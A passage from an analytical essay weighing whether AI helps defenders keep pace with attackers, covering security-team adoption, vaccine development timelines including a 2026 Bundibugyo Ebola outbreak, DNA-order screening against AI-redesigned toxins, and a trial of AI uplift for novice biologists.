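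Many organisations also lack rules for using AI, or haven't told their staff about them. Half of the leaders in the SANS survey said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners.

### Which defenders gain

Attackers' adoption is also partial, and it is harder to observe. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks, but much of it comes from AI companies, each of which can best see the misuse of its own models. Mandiant didn't attribute the breaches of 2025 to AI, but it did find malware that queries a language model while it runs. In a poll by the professional association ISACA, 35% of European organisations couldn't say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them, according to Digitalisation World's *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit*. In the SANS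 survey, 78% of organisations reported such attacks, but that figure includes suspected ones. These figures can't show whether attackers or defenders have adopted AI faster.

AI detection probably narrows the gap for well-funded defenders. They have analysts to check what the AI passes on, logs for it to search, and managers who can approve automatic action in advance. AI saves their analysts a lot of time even if the true saving is well below Microsoft's figure. But the evidence is indirect, because it measures emails and alerts rather than how soon defenders removed an intruder.

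For everyone else, the evidence doesn't show that the gap is narrowing. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 46% of small organisations and 57% of public-sector organisations lacked security skills, compared with 29% of large ones. A clinic with one IT technician could buy the same AI as a bank, but the technician would have to check its warnings between other jobs, and nobody would see them at night.

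AI could help such organisations more if they shared analysts. In the earlier example, AI cut the alerts people had to check from 10,000 a day to about 810, so a security company with the same staff could watch about 12 times as many clients. The clinic would pay for a small share of a night shift instead of hiring its own night staff. It would still have to give the company access to its network and permission to disconnect machines.

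## Vaccines and biological screening: what AI shortens and what it does not

A hospital can install a software patch on the day it arrives if it accepts the risk of an outage. A new vaccine takes longer, because researchers need months of human trials to learn whether it works. The claim that defenders can keep up with attackers if both have the same AI is therefore harder to support in biology.

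### Where the time goes

Getting a vaccine to the public involves five kinds of work: design, laboratory testing, human trials, manufacturing and delivery. In design, scientists choose an *antigen*, the piece of a germ that the immune system will learn to recognise. They then test the design on cells and animals. Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, Phase 2 compares doses in hundreds, and Phase 3 enrols thousands to measure whether the vaccine prevents disease.

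Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was one of the first two to use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The table shows how long each step took. The last row counts every COVID-19 vaccine then in use in the United States.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Manufacture of the first batch for trials | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
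| Checks on the batch and permission to test it | 7 February–16 March | 38 |
| Early human trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 trial, up to its first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further follow-up and the regulator's review | 16 November–18 December | 32 |
| Delivery, until half of US adults were fully vaccinated | 18 December–25 May 2021 | 158 |

The whole process took 500 days, and design took two of them. If AI had made design instant, the process would still have taken 498 days. If AI had also halved the 38 days of checks before the first injection and the 32 days of follow-up and review at the end, it would have saved another 35 days. By the time the US regulator authorised the vaccine, more than 1.6 million people worldwide had died of confirmed COVID-19.

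The two days do not include the years scientists had spent studying the related coronavirus that causes MERS and learning how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. For a virus that nobody had studied, design could take much longer and AI could save much more time.

The table has no separate row for laboratory testing because animal studies ran alongside the first human trials. Manufacturers also made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments took on much of the financial risk. The fastest vaccine development before 2020, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Most of the time saved in 2020 came from money and from doing several steps at once.

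### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

A current outbreak follows the same pattern. In May 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over the spread of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). No regulator had approved a vaccine against Bundibugyo.

The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India built a candidate Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine on the same technology as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. An Oxford scientist quoted in Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* says the team went from concept to clinic in eight weeks. The Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses within two weeks, according to ARY News' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026). The first volunteer received the vaccine in Oxford in late July.

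The next step was much slower. Tumaini, the trial that would measure protection, was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October, according to *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The trial began later that month with Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against the Zaire type. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Oxford vaccine was added on 30 November, after independent advisers to WHO had reviewed the animal and Phase 1 data and the DRC's regulator had approved its use in the trial.

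The work before the first injection took eight weeks, and about 18 more passed before efficacy testing began. Even if AI had eliminated those first eight weeks, including manufacturing and approvals, more than two-thirds of the six months would have remained.

During those 18 weeks, confirmed cases in the DRC rose from about 2,500 to more than 12,100, and deaths from about 1,000 to nearly 6,000. Roughly four-fifths of the cases came after the manufacturer had stockpiled the doses. Nobody will know whether the vaccine protects people until Tumaini has results, so using the doses in July might not have prevented those cases.

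The figures also provide the best argument for speeding up the early steps. Cases doubled about every eight weeks over this period, so if the whole programme had run eight weeks earlier, the vaccine would have entered efficacy testing when about half as many people had fallen ill. Faster design shortens the programme only slightly, but in a growing epidemic it can still save thousands of lives.

### What AI has designed so far

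Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that the yearly number of papers on AI and vaccines rose by 5,200% in ten years. Few of the resulting designs have been tested in people. The first vaccine with an antigen designed entirely by AI to be tested in people came from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax. Their software analyzed the genetic sequences of a family of coronaviruses that includes those behind SARS and COVID-19, and produced one antigen meant to protect against all of them.

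The Phase 1 trial gave the vaccine to 39 healthy adults and found no serious side effects, but the immune response was weak. Virus-blocking antibodies rose slightly against the Delta and Omicron variants of COVID-19, and hardly at all against the original strain or SARS. According to Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026), the trial's paper concluded that the data did not support a robust increase in antibodies beyond what volunteers already had. This was a hard test because all the volunteers had already had two or three doses of a COVID-19 vaccine and Omicron was spreading at the time.

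The trial ran from late 2021 to 2023, and its results appeared in June 2026. More than four years after the first injections, the most advanced product of AI antigen design still has Phase 2 and Phase 3 ahead of it. BioSpace's *AI-Designed Universal Coronavirus Vaccine Clears First Human Trial* notes that the vaccine has not yet shown the broad blocking activity that strong protection would probably require. Nobody was treating this trial as an emergency. Newer software may design better antigens, but it wouldn't have sped up the follow-up or the publication.

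The Cambridge vaccine's intended breadth matters more for the lead-time gap than the speed of its design. If one vaccine protected against viruses that have not yet infected people, doctors could give it before an outbreak, and protection would no longer depend on how fast anyone could react. Jonathan Heeney, who led the research, calls this approach "future-proof". The Phase 1 results are too weak to show that it works.

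### Why trials are hard to shorten

Neither of these vaccines is evidence that AI shortens human trials or manufacturing. The Oxford team credits its speed to cooperation between organisations and to a technology it had used before.

A Phase 3 trial is slow mainly because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill, and AI cannot make volunteers encounter the virus sooner. Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers two doses of either its COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo, four weeks apart, and the researchers counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second dose. At the first analysis, 95 volunteers had developed COVID-19, 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group, which meant that the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases.

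Researchers can shorten a trial by choosing volunteers at higher risk. A hypothetical trial that needs 50 cases among 1,000 people on placebo would take five months if 1% of them fell ill each month, but one month if 5% did. Tumaini uses this principle by enrolling the contacts of people with confirmed infections. AI that predicted where an outbreak would spread next could help researchers recruit in the right towns. This may be its most useful role in trials, but it has not been demonstrated.

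Another shortcut is to find out whether an existing vaccine works. CEPI is giving $4.17 million to four projects that test whether blood from thousands of people vaccinated against the Zaire type of Ebola reacts to Bundibugyo virus. *New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses* (2026) says the first results should come within months. A reaction would be encouraging but wouldn't prove protection. CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, said in August that vaccines designed for Bundibugyo would miss the earliest phase of the outbreak "even on the most compressed timelines".

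### Screening DNA orders

Some biological defences are closer to software. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it, and many of those companies use a program to check each order for sequences from known toxins and germs. When someone discovers that the program misses something dangerous, its developers can write a patch.

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI protein design tools could produce versions of a known toxin that screening programs would not recognise. His team tested this in computer simulations and found that they could. The tools also have valuable uses, such as designing antidotes to snake venom, and many are free to download. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) describes the problem and the repair.

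The repair took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. People from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and other organisations worked on it in secret and distributed the patch to DNA companies around the world. They modelled their procedure on how computer security teams handle zero-days, and published their results only after the fix was ready. By comparison, the PHP project took 71 days to release patches for its flaws in 2026.

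After the repair, the screening tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to keep their function and missed about 3%, according to an earlier version of the paper (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*).

The true protection could be better or worse than 97%. It is an average, so some tools may do worse. The researchers also relied on computer predictions to judge which designs would work, without making any of the proteins. If few of the designs would work, the threat was smaller than it looked. If the predictions are unreliable, some working toxins may be among the designs excluded from the 97% figure. Accounts of the original problem also differ. Microsoft's website says the redesigned sequences passed the existing filters undetected, while the paper's earlier version says only that some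 of the tools could not detect them reliably.

Existing programs compare an order with proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre identifies a harder task, predicting harmful proteins that nobody has made yet. Compiling the list of known dangers also takes work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that governments' lists of dangerous toxins and germs don't specify genetic sequences, so an industry group set up a separate organisation in 2025 to help agree on which sequences the programs should catch. AI can propose entries, but experts have to decide which to include.

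The case for equal access is stronger here than for most software. A few developers and DNA companies can install the patch, and it then covers all of their customers. Defenders also had the same tools as attackers and used them to find the weakness first. No one is known to have exploited it before the fix, so the gap closed for companies that installed the patch promptly.

The patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) pointed out that US federal law did not require screening, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. That order involved no AI-designed protein, and a better program can't make up for a supplier's careless handling of orders. A law requiring every supplier to screen would address this more directly than better AI would.

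### Physical work slows attackers too

Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to do slow physical work, and AI can't do it for them. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A random half had the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

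Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI often gave wrong answers when the work required a specific genetic sequence or chemical, and users' belief that it was helping them fell during the study.

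The result doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and some of them might have finished if they had had sixteen weeks instead of eight.

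Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range is consistent with a doubling but makes a tripling on a typical task unlikely, at least for beginners working by hand. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

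The models in the trial are now more than a year old. A newer one might correct the wrong sequences, removing an obstacle unrelated to manual skill, but beginners would still lose cell cultures to contamination and need weeks of practice. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from good advice.

### Does biology favour attack?

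Amodei argues that biology is much worse for defenders than software. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment all require people to organise quickly across whole populations. Unless they respond extremely fast, which he says they rarely do, most of the harm happens before the response. He thinks defence might keep up with AI attacks on computers if people invest in it, but that in biology the main protection for now is to stop attackers from getting help. Anthropic uses a separate program to block answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. This is the opposite of equal access, since it withholds one use of a model from everybody.

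The vaccine timelines support his view of response speed. Moderna's programme, among the fastest ever, still took 342 days to reach authorisation. His view of attackers is less certain, because having the skill to carry out an attack evidently doesn't make people want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the country's deadliest biological attack in modern times.

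Amodei replies that skill and motive rarely occur in the same person, and that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. He concedes that many of them may lack the patience for a process that takes months. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this some support, since 25 of its 153 volunteers left early or missed too many sessions, though the task was harmless and they faced no risk by continuing. Amodei still considers impatience too weak a protection to rely on, because one determined group would be enough. He is right that the danger depends on rare exceptions, which the average novice in a trial can't represent.

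### Defences in place before an outbreak

A defence already working when an outbreak begins has no lead-time gap. Buterin's clean air is one example. Amodei's list has others, including ultraviolet lamps that disinfect air, better protective equipment and vaccines against the most likely germs. Cleaning the air doesn't require identifying the germ, so it could work against a newly designed virus.

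Even a partial defence can gain far more time than faster vaccine design, which could have saved Moderna at most two days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with a new virus infects 2.5 others five days later. Starting from one case, the outbreak reaches 10,000 new cases per five-day round after about 50 days. If cleaner air halved the spread to 1.25 infections per person, reaching that level would take about 206 days.

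The extra 156 days would still not be enough for a vaccine that took 342 days. But the benefit increases steeply as the spread falls. Cutting the spread by 55% would delay that point to about 390 days, and cutting it by 60% would stop the outbreak from growing. These defences therefore work best in combination, and a measure that looks too weak alone may still give a vaccine time to arrive. The calculation assumes that clean air reaches every place where people infect one another, including homes and buses. If it reached only offices, the delay would be much shorter.

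AI contributes little to the slowest part of this plan, fitting equipment in millions of buildings. It could help design cheaper lamps or filters, but landlords would still have little reason to buy them for an outbreak that may never come.

The Course Correct raises a different objection, that a defence can make some conflicts safer and others more dangerous. In its fictional example, a country with a contagious weapon has never used it for fear that the disease would come back across the border. Its neighbour then builds impenetrable border walls, which remove that fear. A similar problem could arise if a government vaccinated only its own people against a disease it could spread. The objection is much weaker when the threat is a lone attacker or a natural outbreak, where it is clear who the defenders are, and weakest for measures that many countries adopt together.

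Stockpiling vaccines is cheaper than refitting buildings. Scientists have known of Bundibugyo virus since an outbreak in Uganda in 2007, but nobody finished a vaccine in the almost 19 years before the current emergency. CEPI initially committed up to $8.6 million to the Oxford candidate. If vaccines against ten neglected viruses each cost about the same, developers could take all ten into a first human trial for roughly $86 million, and AI could lower the cost of the design work.

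But having a vaccine ready would not have been enough. Ervebo already had a licence and a manufacturer when WHO declared the emergency in May, but Tumaini didn't start testing it until October. Doubt about whether a vaccine against another virus was worth testing may explain part of the delay. Preparing the trial also took some of the time, because it needed a plan, trained staff and approval. Governments and researchers could prepare those in advance too, so they would only need to find volunteers on the first day of an outbreak.
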